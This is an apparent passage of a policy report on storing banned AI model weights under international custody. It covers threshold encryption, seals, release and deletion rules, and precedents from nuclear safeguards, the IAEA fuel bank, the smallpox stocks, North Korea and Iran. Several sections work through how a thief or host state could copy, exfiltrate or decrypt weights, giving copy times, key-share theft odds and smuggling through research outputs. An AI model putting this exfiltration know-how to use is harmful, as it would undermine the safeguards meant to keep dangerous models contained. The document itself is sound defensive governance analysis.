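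If an IAEA camera fails for a day, inspectors can measure the plutonium again to check that it is still there and start a new record, though they may never find out what happened that day. If the same failure happened at a site storing model weights, the custodian could confirm that the file was undamaged but would still have to assume that someone might have copied it.

Copying time depends on the speed of the connection. A 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, copying it takes 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 16 million seconds, or 185 days. The parties could therefore fit the enclosure with a single socket limited to 1 megabit per second. A thief who connected a cable just after one monthly inspection would have only about 16 per cent of the file by the next.

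The limit would not stop a thief who opened the enclosure and connected the drives to faster equipment. Copying the whole file would take less than seven minutes from a solid-state drive that reads 5 gigabytes per second, but more than two hours from a hard disk that reads 250 megabytes per second. Slower disks would therefore be safer, provided that the parties did not split the file across several disks that a thief could read at the same time.

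The IAEA reports that its cameras, electronic seals and other unattended systems exceeded 99.9 per cent availability in the year to June 2025. It calculates this from the number of failures per use. A camera that worked for 99.9 per cent of the hours in a year would be off for almost nine hours, about twice as long as a thief would need to copy the file at 1 gigabit per second. The custodian would need overlapping systems with separate power supplies, so that no single failure left the store unwatched.

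Encryption makes an unnoticed opening of the hardware much less dangerous, because a thief would get only ciphertext and would still need enough key shares to read it. An engineer can shrink unencrypted weights to a quarter of their size, but the thief could not shrink the ciphertext before copying it because it looks like random data. However, the thief could keep the copy indefinitely and decrypt it after stealing enough key shares. Replacing the shares would not prevent this if the private key stayed the same, because the new shares would also decrypt the old copy.

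The shareholders could also replace the private key to keep a stolen copy of the encrypted weights unreadable. They would recover the short file key, encrypt it with a new public key and erase their shares of the old private key. Nobody would have to decrypt the weights, although a dishonest participant might copy the file key while it was exposed. With a 3-of-5 key, the replacement would work if at least three shareholders erased their old shares, since the remaining two shares would be too few to use the old key.

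The parties could replace the private key every year as a precaution rather than wait for a broken seal, because someone might open the storage unnoticed. In the earlier example of a 3-of-5 key, renewing only the shares each year left thieves with about a 0.03 per cent chance of recovering the key over 30 years. If the shareholders also replaced the private key each year and erased the old shares, a thief who copied the ciphertext at the start of the first year would have to steal three shares within that year, and the chance would fall to about 0.001 per cent.

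This calculation applies to an outside thief. If the host state already had enough shares, or could get them from allies, it could copy the ciphertext during a single unnoticed opening and decrypt it elsewhere. Inspectors would later find the seals apparently intact and every block of the file in place.

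## Deciding who may open the store, and for what

The key shares determine how many parties must agree before anyone can decrypt the weights, but they don't limit what the parties may do with the weights afterward. The treaty would need separate rules on which reasons justify opening the store. States have faced similar questions with plutonium, reactor fuel and the smallpox virus, but they agreed on clear rules in advance only for reactor fuel.

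### Five reasons to open it

Moving the weights to a new store carries the least risk. Drives age and host states can become unstable, so the custodian will sometimes have to move the ciphertext. Moving it requires no key shares because the weights stay encrypted. Inspectors would break the seals, copy the ciphertext to new drives, compare the hashes and destroy the old drives. A lenient rule could let the custodian order a move on its own authority if it notified all the parties and let them send observers. The host state might object, because an unscheduled move looks like an accusation. The treaty should therefore require the host to consent to later moves when it agrees to take the store.

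A party might also need the weights as evidence. Suppose inspectors find a suspicious file and want to know whether it is a variant of a deposited model. They could load both into a protected computer that reports only whether they match. The rule would have to specify who can request a comparison and what happens if the accused state refuses to use its key shares. The treaty could count a refusal as evidence against that state. The state would surely object, and depositors might too, because a rival could invent an accusation to get their weights decrypted. Inspectors can avoid opening the store for most of these comparisons if they record enough reference answers before sealing the deposit.

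Safety researchers may want to study a banned model to learn how to build safer ones. The treaty could require a committee of scientists from several states to approve each project, and to reject any that could use a weaker model instead. States that fear the model may oppose all such research. The depositor may not want foreign scientists to learn how its model works, and its rivals may suspect its scientists of using research as a cover for running a model that nobody else can run.

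The depositor will want its weights back when the ban ends. If it could demand them at any time, custody would prevent very little. But if the other parties could refuse indefinitely, the depositor would have less reason to hand over the weights instead of hiding a copy. The rule for returning weights should define how the ban ends, who certifies this, and who receives the weights if the company that deposited them has gone bankrupt or been sold abroad. Leaving the treaty should not be a reason to return them. Rivals would probably object to any return that put the depositor ahead again. Returning everyone's models on the same day would help only rivals that had deposited something comparable.

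After final deletion, the parties could get the model back only by training it again. States that worry about theft would favour deletion, while the depositor and some researchers would oppose it. A treaty could require a large majority for deletion, but splitting the key couldn't enforce that rule. If decryption takes six of nine key shares, any four holders can make the deposit permanently unreadable by destroying theirs. This also makes deletion easier to trust, because a state whose share is indispensable can erase it and know that nobody will decrypt the deposit, whether or not the others erase theirs.

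### Running a model without releasing its weights

Researchers can often study a model without receiving its weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google was not allowed to see. The test ran on Google's hardware in a trusted execution environment, a type of protected chip area that inspectors could also use to check for decoys. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score for Gemini.

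The pilot is encouraging because it used a major commercial model, whereas much of the earlier work on such methods was theoretical. However, Google already had the weights and had no reason to steal them from its own machines, while the government hosting a custody store might try to steal the weights held there. It also didn't matter whether Google still had the weights after the test. A custodian would have to make sure that no unencrypted copy remained, for example by cutting the power after each session and destroying any drives in the machine.

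The shareholders can build part of this rule into the decryption. Before taking part, each shareholder would check the chip's signed report to confirm that the chip was running the approved research program. The shareholder would then encrypt its part of the result so that only that chip could read it. The shareholders could therefore all approve a research session without receiving the weights. This works only if the chip withstands physical attack, so the parties would still need guards and inspectors in the room.

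They would also have to control what the researchers take out. Suppose the committee allows 10 megabytes of text per session, well over a million words. A rigged program that hid pieces of the weights in this text would need 50,000 sessions to smuggle out a model compressed to 500 gigabytes. Copying some of the model's abilities would take much less text, because developers can train another model to imitate its answers, which is called distillation. A single answer might also be dangerous, such as a working attack on widely used software or a much cheaper way to train AI. Someone would have to read the output before it left the building, and might not recognise the danger.

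Some researchers need more than the model's answers. Those who study how a model works record its internal calculations, which can take up far more space than the text it produces. They could send an analysis program into the store and take out only a summary. Others want to train the model further to see how its behaviour changes. This produces new weights, which inspectors would have to delete or add to the deposit.

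The treaty should set a higher threshold for releasing the weights than for research, because the parties can stop approving research sessions if something goes wrong, but they can't recall a file once someone has copied it. Returning weights should require the same threshold as releasing them.

### The two voting rules in Forethought's proposal

Forethought's January 2026 proposal requires six of the nine founding states to agree before anyone can decrypt the weights, and has a separate rule for releasing them. The proposal is for a project to build AGI, not for storing banned models.

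Votes would depend on each state's share of the project's equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. A further 10 per cent would go to countries that refrain from training large models without permission, and other states and investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Releasing a model's weights would be a "major decision", which would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

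The two rules give different results. The table assumes that the eight smaller founders hold equal shares, that all equity carries votes, and that no one else votes with the listed group.

| Founders in favour | Share of votes | Can they decrypt? | Can they approve a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | No | No |
| Six founders without the United States | 11.25% | Yes | No |
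| The United States and five others | 61.4% | Yes | No |
| All nine | 67% | Yes | Yes |

Six founders could therefore decrypt the weights without the United States, although its 52 per cent would let it block any major decision. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 exclude the United States. Such a group would have no right to release the weights, but the encryption would not stop it. Half of the project's computing capacity would be outside the United States, so the group might well have the chips to run the model too.

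The proposal could fix this by requiring the American share for any decryption. The United States would still need five other founders to decrypt, so the protection against an American takeover would remain. It would gain a veto over decryption, but its votes already give it a veto over release. If a custody treaty included China, the United States and China would presumably each demand that their own share be required.

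The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix instead requires two-thirds of the votes for release and doesn't mention the separate agreement of the founders. Companies can buy equity but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and only the countries' equity counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could approve a release alone. It would still need five other founders to decrypt the weights. Negotiators should write the voting rule and the key rule together, because a state will try to use whichever suits it better.

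Forethought proposes dividing the encrypted weights only "if technically feasible". A footnote, also in the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests only Shamir's secret sharing or a similar method. That would be enough to protect a model in storage. But the project would use its models every day, and ordinary chips need the unencrypted weights to run them. Once six founders had approved decryption, American officials might be able to copy the weights from a data centre on their own territory, which secret sharing does not prevent.

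As a safeguard, the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Another footnote acknowledges that the United States might not accept this, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. Forethought describes the whole text as closer to a work in progress than its usual publications are. The decryption rule would suit a custody store better than the project it was written for, because a sealed model would rarely run.

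### Why states never deposited plutonium with the IAEA

Since its founding, the IAEA has had the power on paper, under Article XII.A.5 of its Statute, to require states to deposit with it any plutonium and other fissile material they don't need for peaceful reactors or research. The power applies only to the agency's own projects and to arrangements under which states have asked for safeguards. Another article requires the agency to protect stored material against "forcible seizure" and to avoid concentrating large amounts in one country or region.

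Article XII.A.5 also has a release rule that strongly favours the depositor. If the state asks for its material back for a permitted use under safeguards, the agency must return it promptly. But no member state has tried to use these provisions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Other Fissile Material* (2018).

The most serious attempt began in December 1978, when the IAEA's Director General convened an expert group on international plutonium storage. According to the Nautilus Institute's *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (1997), the group had trouble deciding how much plutonium counted as "excess", where the stores should be, and when the agency should release the contents. Under the strictest scheme, all plutonium stocks would be under continuous IAEA control. To withdraw any, a state would have to submit a "statement of use", which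 the agency could assess before releasing the plutonium. Under the loosest, states would register their surplus voluntarily and get it back immediately on request. The main dispute was whether the IAEA could withhold plutonium if it doubted that the state would use it peacefully.

The group spent three years on a single plan. In early 1982, some developing countries proposed a less restrictive one, and three other countries responded with a plan stricter than the original (de Montmollin, 1983, *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage*). The group sent all three plans to the IAEA's Board of Governors without recommending any. The board did not grant the Director General's request to continue the study. According to the James Martin Center, the states with civil plutonium programmes saw no need for other countries to be involved.

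An expert group that reported to the IAEA (2005) reviewed this failure and several similar ones, and attributed them mainly to disagreement over what commitments a state must make before taking part. States that planned to use plutonium as fuel also worried that suppliers might cut them off. Then orders for new reactors slowed, and the expected surge in plutonium production looked less urgent. The Nautilus Institute puts more weight on sovereignty. In its account, most governments thought that inspections and national security measures were enough, and that the extra security from international control wasn't worth the loss of independence.

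These explanations are compatible. The owners already held their plutonium legally, at home and often under inspection, so depositing it would have made their access less certain and given them little in return. In 1998 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines that nine states had agreed on. These states publish their plutonium holdings every year, but nobody checks that they follow the guidelines. In 2018 the group was meeting for less than an hour a year.

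A ban on AI models would avoid the argument about "excess", because nobody would have a lawful use for a banned model outside the store. An owner who refused to deposit one would be breaking the treaty, whereas the plutonium owners were within their rights to refuse. But the parties would still have to decide whether the custodian can refuse to return a deposit. The IAEA's founders avoided that question by promising prompt return, but the parties to a ban on AI models cannot make that promise. They should settle the conditions for return before the first deposit, because a depositor that dislikes the conditions loses little by ending its cooperation while it still holds the weights.

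### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA later came to own nuclear material that it stores for others. The 2005 expert group had suggested that the agency might run a fuel bank, and the Board of Governors approved one in December 2010. The bank is at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, and received its first uranium in 2019. It can hold up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough for one full fuel load in a large power reactor. Donors, including the United States, the European Union and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, provided $150 million. The agency bought the uranium on the market, so no depositor can ask for it back.

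The board set the release rules in advance. A state can buy uranium from the bank if:

- something has interrupted its supply and it can't obtain fuel on the commercial market or by other means;
- it has an agreement in force that places all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards;
- the IAEA has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and the board is not considering any problem with its safeguards.

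The Director General decides whether the state meets these conditions, so other governments don't vote on each request. The state pays the market price, which lets the IAEA restock. No state is known to have drawn on the bank, so nobody knows how well the rules would work in a serious dispute.

A custodian could use rules like these for moving a deposit or comparing it with a suspicious file, because the conditions would be facts it could check, such as the age of the drives or whether inspectors had found a file that resembled the deposit. Such rules are much less suited to releasing weights, because deciding whether a model has become safe to release takes judgement, and governments may not trust one official to decide. A mistaken release would also do more damage than it would with low-enriched uranium. The uranium needs further enrichment before anyone can make a bomb with it, and inspectors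 can continue to monitor it after it leaves the bank, whereas the recipient of a weights file can run the model and copy it at once.

The IAEA also has the advantage of owning the fuel in its bank. If the custodian likewise bought the weights, the depositor would have no claim to their return. The IAEA's Statute offers a precedent for paying, since it provides for reimbursing members that supply material. But a leading AI model may have cost more to train than the whole fuel bank cost, and its owner would probably want compensation for lost profits as well. Taxpayers might also resent paying a company for a model that their government had just declared too dangerous to use.

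### The smallpox stocks

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Laboratories around the world then destroyed their samples of variola, the smallpox virus, or sent them to one of two authorised stores. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The other was in Moscow and is now at Vector, a Russian research centre in Siberia.

WHO's member states meant the two stores to be temporary. In 1996 their annual meeting, the World Health Assembly, set 30 June 1999 as the date for destroying the remaining virus. In 1999 the assembly postponed this until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it allowed the laboratories to keep the virus for further research without setting a new date. In a 2007 resolution, it repeated that they should eventually destroy the virus and called for a major review of the research so that it could agree on a date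 in 2011. It did not agree on one then or in 2014. WHO's *78th WHA Individual Statements* lists the stocks on the agenda of the May 2025 assembly only as a progress report under the 2007 resolution. The assembly still held that the two countries should destroy the virus, but it had not set a new date.

Supporters of destruction mainly fear an accident. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory in the building where she worked. Most people alive today have never had the vaccine. Scientists have sequenced the virus's genome and developed safer vaccines, and American regulators approved the first smallpox drug in 2018, so there is less need for live virus than in 1999. Destroying the official stocks would also simplify the law, because anyone who still had the virus would clearly be breaking the rules.

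Supporters of keeping the virus reply that a government or terrorist group may have a secret stock. They want more drugs, vaccines and tests in case of an attack, and some of this work requires live virus. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by post. Anyone able to do the same with variola would not need the official stocks. Supporters of keeping the stocks conclude that destroying them would achieve little, while opponents conclude that keeping them is unnecessary because scientists could recreate the virus if needed.

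States would probably have a similar argument about stored weights. Those that suspected a rival of hiding a copy would want to keep the official one so that researchers could use it to prepare defences against the hidden one. That suspicion might never go away, so states might always have a reason to postpone deletion.

WHO has an advisory committee of scientists that reviews proposed experiments with live variola, and it sends teams to inspect the two laboratories that store the virus, normally every two years. It also bars any other laboratory from holding more than 20 per cent of the virus's genome. *Smallpox eradication*, a briefing by the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, reports that members of WHO's Executive Board have suggested that WHO ensure regular inspections of both stores. A custodian could copy this system for research on stored models, but the research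 committee should not also decide how long to keep them, because scientists who work with a dangerous model will usually be able to think of another useful experiment.

The inspections cover only the two official stores. In July 2014, weeks after the assembly had again failed to set a date, staff found six vials labelled variola in a Food and Drug Administration laboratory's cold-storage room, which they were clearing out on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland. The vials apparently dated from the 1950s, and nobody seems to have hidden them deliberately. The CDC found live virus in at least two and destroyed all six in February 2015 while WHO observers watched. If the United States could overlook live smallpox virus in a government building for decades, an AI company could easily overlook an old backup.

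The Soviet Union, which ran one of the two authorised stores, also deliberately violated the arrangement by secretly developing smallpox as a weapon. Its official role gave it a legitimate reason to employ smallpox experts and handle the virus. A state that hosted both the store and the research on its contents would have similar cover, which is a good reason to put the researchers under international supervision even when the host provides the building.

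### What happens when the parties cannot agree

The United States and Russia hold the smallpox virus and have been the main opponents of an early date for destroying it. The assembly can pass resolutions, but it can't have the vials destroyed without their cooperation, so every failure to agree has had the result they preferred. In the plutonium talks, deadlock also favoured the owners, who kept their material at home.

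In a sealed store with a high threshold for opening it, deadlock would leave the weights encrypted and unused. For states that fear the model, this is better than either precedent, but it is bad for a depositor that hopes to get the model back. A depositor that expects decades of deadlock may decide that custody amounts to deletion.

The treaty could instead require deletion on a fixed date unless two-thirds of the parties vote to continue. The smallpox deadlines failed because the assembly that set them could also move them, and because the two holders would have had to destroy the virus themselves. A custodian's deadline could be firmer because, on the agreed date, any group of shareholders large enough to block decryption could destroy its shares, whatever the host state wanted. The enclosure could also contain a timer that erased an outer key unless enough shareholders sent a renewal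 code. But the timer might fail, and a minority that wanted the model gone could force the erasure by withholding its codes.

Returning the weights automatically on a fixed date would instead favour the depositor, who could get them back by blocking every extension. If the parties can't agree on one default for every case, they could set one for each reason to open the store. For example, permission for a research project could expire after a year, while a move to a new store could go ahead unless enough parties objected within 30 days.

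The draft treaty in Forethought's proposal is an interim arrangement that the members must replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. It does not specify what happens to the encrypted weights if they miss that deadline. The founders would presumably keep their shares and continue under the interim rules, much as the two laboratories have kept the smallpox virus since 1999.

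## What happens when a host state breaks the seals

A seal cannot stop the government that controls the building from taking what is inside. North Korea cut the IAEA's seals in December 2002 and extracted plutonium for weapons from the fuel that had been under seal. In Iran, the IAEA lost track of uranium close to weapons grade after Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has kept inspectors away from those sites since.

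### North Korea in 2002

In October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze plutonium production at its Nyongbyon complex in exchange for fuel oil and new power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at the complex to check the freeze, which included monitoring a pool of about 8,000 used fuel rods. North Korea could use the plutonium in the rods for weapons only after separating it chemically, a step called reprocessing. The reprocessing plant was at the same complex and was also under seal.

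The deal collapsed in late 2002. The United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the consortium supplying the oil suspended deliveries. On 12 December, North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras and warned that it might otherwise act alone. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records what followed:

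- On 21 December, North Korea cut most of the seals at the reactor and disabled surveillance equipment there.
- On 22 December, it cut every seal at the pool and disabled the cameras.
- On 23 and 24 December, it broke seals at the fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants.
- On 27 December, it told the IAEA that the inspectors had to leave. The last two were due to go on 31 December.

The inspectors saw North Korea break the seals. According to the IAEA, North Korean staff covered the cameras and turned them to the wall, and the inspectors took home the cut seals and the recordings from 15 cameras.

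When an American delegation visited in January 2004, many of the canisters in the pool were open or missing (Hecker, 2004, *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*). Hecker, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, picked a closed one at random, and it was empty. His hosts said they had reprocessed all the rods between mid-January and the end of June 2003. The rods could have yielded an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, or three to four of the IAEA's significant quantities. Hecker could not confirm during the visit that the reprocessing plant had run. *Assessing North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Hecker, 2008) states as fact that North Korea had reprocessed the rods, and estimates its total plutonium stock at 40 to 50 kilograms, enough for about six to eight bombs.

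For eight years, the seals and cameras had given other governments evidence that the rods were still in the pool, and they let those governments know to the day when that evidence ended. They did not physically prevent North Korea from removing the rods. North Korea had left them alone because it was receiving oil and expected reactors, and because it knew inspectors would notice if it broke the seals. Once the oil stopped, it no longer minded if they noticed. Other governments had about three weeks' warning before reprocessing began, by North Korea's account, and six months before it finished, but they did not stop it.

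Inspectors also could not learn anything about the suspected enrichment programme from the seals, because the seals covered only declared sites. After the inspectors left, the IAEA could not track the plutonium either. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007) repeated that the agency had been unable to draw any conclusions about North Korea's nuclear activities since 31 December 2002.

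### Iran since 2022

In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised Iran for not cooperating, Iran removed 27 cameras that the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. Some of them monitored workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium, but they could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran was making and storing elsewhere. The IAEA later said it could not restore this part of its record. Inspectors would likewise be unable to tell how many copies of model weights a host state had made and hidden after breaking the seals.

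The IAEA lost track of the uranium itself in 2025. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June, the United States joined on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month. Iran later let inspectors visit undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power station, but not the bombed ones. It owed the agency a special report on its nuclear material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60 per cent for as many as ten bombs, if it chose to build them. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent.

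The position had not improved by 13 November 2026, when the IAEA circulated its latest report. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that inspectors cannot locate or verify 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material. The IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. In March 2026, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said he believed that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian news site's version of the November report, says that satellite images from early 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance, though such images cannot show what the vehicles carried.

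Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Monitoring had therefore shown how much uranium Iran had when the war began, but not what happened to it afterwards. It prevented neither Iran's build-up of the stock nor the attacks on its nuclear sites. Monitoring broke down differently in Iran than in North Korea. Foreign attacks interrupted it, and Iran then refused to restore it at the damaged sites. Iran says the damage makes safe access impossible. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reports that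 Iran also told the IAEA that talks on restarting inspections could not resume while the US president was threatening further attacks. A state hosting a store of weights could make the same arguments after an attack. The other parties would not know whether the drives were under the rubble or the host had removed them.

### What a state gains by seizing a store of weights

A state that seizes a store of weights gets only ciphertext. What it can do next depends on whether it can also get enough key shares and whether it already had a hidden copy.

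| What the host state has | What the other parties notice | When it could run the model | What the others can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ciphertext | The broken seals | Not until it obtains enough shares or breaks the encryption | Destroy key shares so that the seized copy stays unreadable |
| The ciphertext and enough key shares | The broken seals | Within hours, if it has the chips | Impose sanctions and try to restrict its access to chips |
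| A hidden copy | Nothing, because it has no need to open the store | At once, if it has the chips | Look for the copy or signs of its use |

Even with only the ciphertext, the host can destroy the official copy or threaten to.

A host that already has some shares of the key is much more likely to get enough to reconstruct it. Suppose any three of five shares are enough, and the host has a 10 per cent chance of obtaining each share it does not hold, independently of the others. A host without any shares has a probability of 0.00856 of getting the three it needs. If it starts with one share, it needs only two of the other four, and the probability rises to 0.052, about six times as high. Coercion makes this worse, because if the custodian's headquarters were in the host state, the police could detain several people who hold shares on the same morning.

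A host state that has a hidden copy of the weights gains nothing by breaking the seals and would only alert the other parties. Intact seals are therefore no evidence against a hidden copy, which is the most dangerous violation.

Unlike sealed plutonium, encrypted weights can still be protected after the host state seizes them. Once North Korea controlled the storage pool, nobody abroad could make the spent fuel rods useless to it without using force, and it had a reprocessing plant nearby to extract the plutonium. With encrypted weights, the other parties can keep the key shares in other countries and destroy them after the host has taken the drives. This protection fails if the host kept a copy of the file key when the parties encrypted the weights, which is one reason not to store the weights in the depositor's territory.

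### Where to put the store, and how many to build

The depositor's own territory is also a poor choice because the depositor knows the model best and probably has the chips to run it. A rival's territory may be safer than it sounds. If the key rule requires the depositor's share, the rival cannot read the weights, and the depositor cannot seize them without attacking the rival. But the rival would get the model if it broke the encryption or stole the missing shares.

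A third country with few AI chips and no key shares would have the least to gain from seizing the stored weights. No one who holds a key share should live or work there. But such a country might be unable to resist a powerful neighbour, so the parties would have to consider who could invade it as well as whether its government was honest.

Duplicate stores protect against loss but give thieves more places to attack. If each of two stores has a 5 per cent chance of seizure over ten years, independently of the other, the chance of losing both copies is 0.05², or 0.25 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single store. But the chance that somebody seizes at least one rises to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. Plutonium is different because dividing 80 kilograms equally between two sites leaves only 40 at each, whereas each duplicate store contains the whole model.

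The parties could reverse these odds by splitting the ciphertext instead of duplicating it. They would generate a random file of the same size, combine it with the ciphertext bit by bit, and store the random file in one country and the result in another. Neither file is useful alone, even to someone with the complete key. In the same example, the chance that one attacker or several working together seize both parts is 0.25 per cent, but the chance of losing the model is 9.75 per cent.

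If the parties prefer duplicates, they should encrypt each copy with its own file key and protect each file key with its own private key. Each shareholder would hold one share of each private key. After a seizure, the shareholders could destroy their shares for the seized store and still open the other. If both stores used the same key, they would have to choose between keeping a usable deposit and making the stolen copy permanently unreadable.

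### How long the lock matters if a state retrains

A state that cannot decrypt a stored model might train an equally capable one instead. If the original took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 10,000 H100 chips would need about four months to repeat the run at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. A state with that many unmonitored chips would therefore save about four months by seizing the store and decrypting the weights.

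A state saves less by breaking the seals as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Once the requirement falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP, a state could train an equivalent model within the limit in the MIRI drafts, though it would still have to report the run. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, this hundredfold reduction takes ln 100 / ln *r* years, which is about 4.2 years for *r* = 3 and about 2.6 years for *r* = 6.

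The threefold rate is close to the central estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which Scher and colleagues cite on this point. Ho and colleagues used more than 200 test results for models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen 2.8-fold a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

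Sixfold is therefore a fast scenario, slightly outside that interval. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho wrote with other colleagues, used a wider range of tests and found higher rates than the earlier work.

Neither rate is a reliable forecast for a particular model. The 2024 estimate is based on how well models predict ordinary text, and the computation needed for an ability such as finding software flaws may fall faster or more slowly. The 2024 data also end before developers began to spend heavily on training models to reason. A state with access to the original model's answers might need even less computation, because it could use distillation.

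Halting research would make the lock matter for longer. Scher and colleagues want to ban research into better training methods as well as large training runs. Nobody knows how much such a ban would slow progress, so the last three rows below are only illustrations.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2.6 |
| Threefold | 4.2 |
| 1.8-fold (slow end of the 2024 estimate) | 7.8 |
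| 1.5-fold (research ban partly effective) | 11.4 |
| 1.2-fold (research ban mostly effective) | 25 |
| None | Never |

The ban could not undo methods discovered between the model's training and the treaty's signing, so the starting figure might already be well below 10²⁶. The agency could also lower the training limit over time, which both MIRI drafts allow. If it cut the limit as fast as the requirement fell, developers could never lawfully train a model that matched the stored one.

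A state that cheats would not have to wait for the lawful limit. With 1,000 hidden H100s, it could repeat the 10²⁶ run in about 3.2 years. If the computing required fell threefold in the first year, the state could start after that year, train for 1.1 years and finish in about 2.1 years total. Stealing and decrypting a copy of the weights would therefore save that state about two years.

A key that stays secret for five or ten years might be enough for many models if there is no research ban. Under an effective ban, a model deposited decades earlier could still be among the most capable in existence, and the custodian would need to guard it as carefully as on the first day.

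### Notification, key destruction and sanctions

If a seal breaks, the equipment should alert every party simultaneously, without waiting for the custodian's board to meet, because a state with the ciphertext and enough shares could be running the model the same day. The IAEA's board adopted a resolution on North Korea 16 days after North Korea cut the first seals, which was still before North Korea says it began reprocessing. In the Iranian case, the board reported the shutout to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after inspectors lost access.

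If the host has too few shares to decrypt the weights, the other shareholders have time to check for a false alarm. They could first suspend all decryption and give the host, say, 48 hours to admit inspectors. If it refused, they would destroy their shares for that store. A 3-of-5 key can't be rebuilt if no more than two usable shares remain. If the host holds one, three of the other four shareholders must destroy theirs. If it has stolen a second, all three remaining shareholders must destroy theirs, because a single refusal would leave enough shares to rebuild the key. A shorter deadline therefore makes sense when the host might already have two shares. Under the nested rule for two rivals and the custodian, either rival could block decryption alone, unless the host had already copied that rival's shares.

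Shareholders could also destroy shares too readily. A government that had always wanted the model deleted could treat a failed camera as a seizure. A host with a hidden copy could break the seals to get the others to destroy the only official copy. Separate keys reduce both dangers because the duplicate would survive with its seals intact.

Sanctions punish the host but don't make a stolen copy unreadable. They also require powerful states to agree. The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, but Russia and China voted against. Both can veto Council action, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls it unlikely. After the board's previous referral, in 2006, the Council did impose a series of sanctions. It suspended them under the 2015 deal, but they returned in 2025 through a procedure designed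 to prevent vetoes, under which sanctions would resume automatically unless the Council voted to continue the relief.

Parties to a ban on AI models could use the same procedure. Sanctions such as a halt to chip exports would start automatically after a confirmed seizure and continue unless a large majority voted to lift them. This would matter most if the host were the United States or China, since either could otherwise veto a response in the Security Council or under the agreement by Scher and colleagues. But the renewed UN sanctions did not get inspectors back into Iran's bombed sites, and a government that valued the model enough might accept the sanctions.

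Bombing a seized store would rarely help. If the host has only the encrypted weights, the other parties can keep it from decrypting them by destroying key shares. If it has already decrypted them, it can copy them to other sites before aircraft arrive.

### Withdrawal and automatic deletion

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 and suspended it that June, a day before it was due to take effect. On 10 January 2003, it announced its withdrawal and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. By its own account, it began reprocessing its spent fuel rods within days. The treaty's members have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid.

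Iran may also try to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reported on 23 November 2026 that members of parliament had already registered withdrawal bills. Iran's foreign ministry said nobody had told it of a decision to leave and that the country still considered itself bound by the treaty, according to Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

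A custody treaty needs different rules for a departing host and a departing shareholder. A host that gives notice of withdrawal should have to let the custodian move the drives abroad before the withdrawal takes effect. If it blocks the move, the parties should treat this as a seizure and destroy the shares for that store. When a shareholder leaves, the others can issue new shares without it, but only if they still have enough to meet the threshold. Under the nested rule, the United States or China could make every deposit permanently unreadable by leaving and taking its number with it. The parties would have to accept that risk or agree on a replacement number while both countries were still members.

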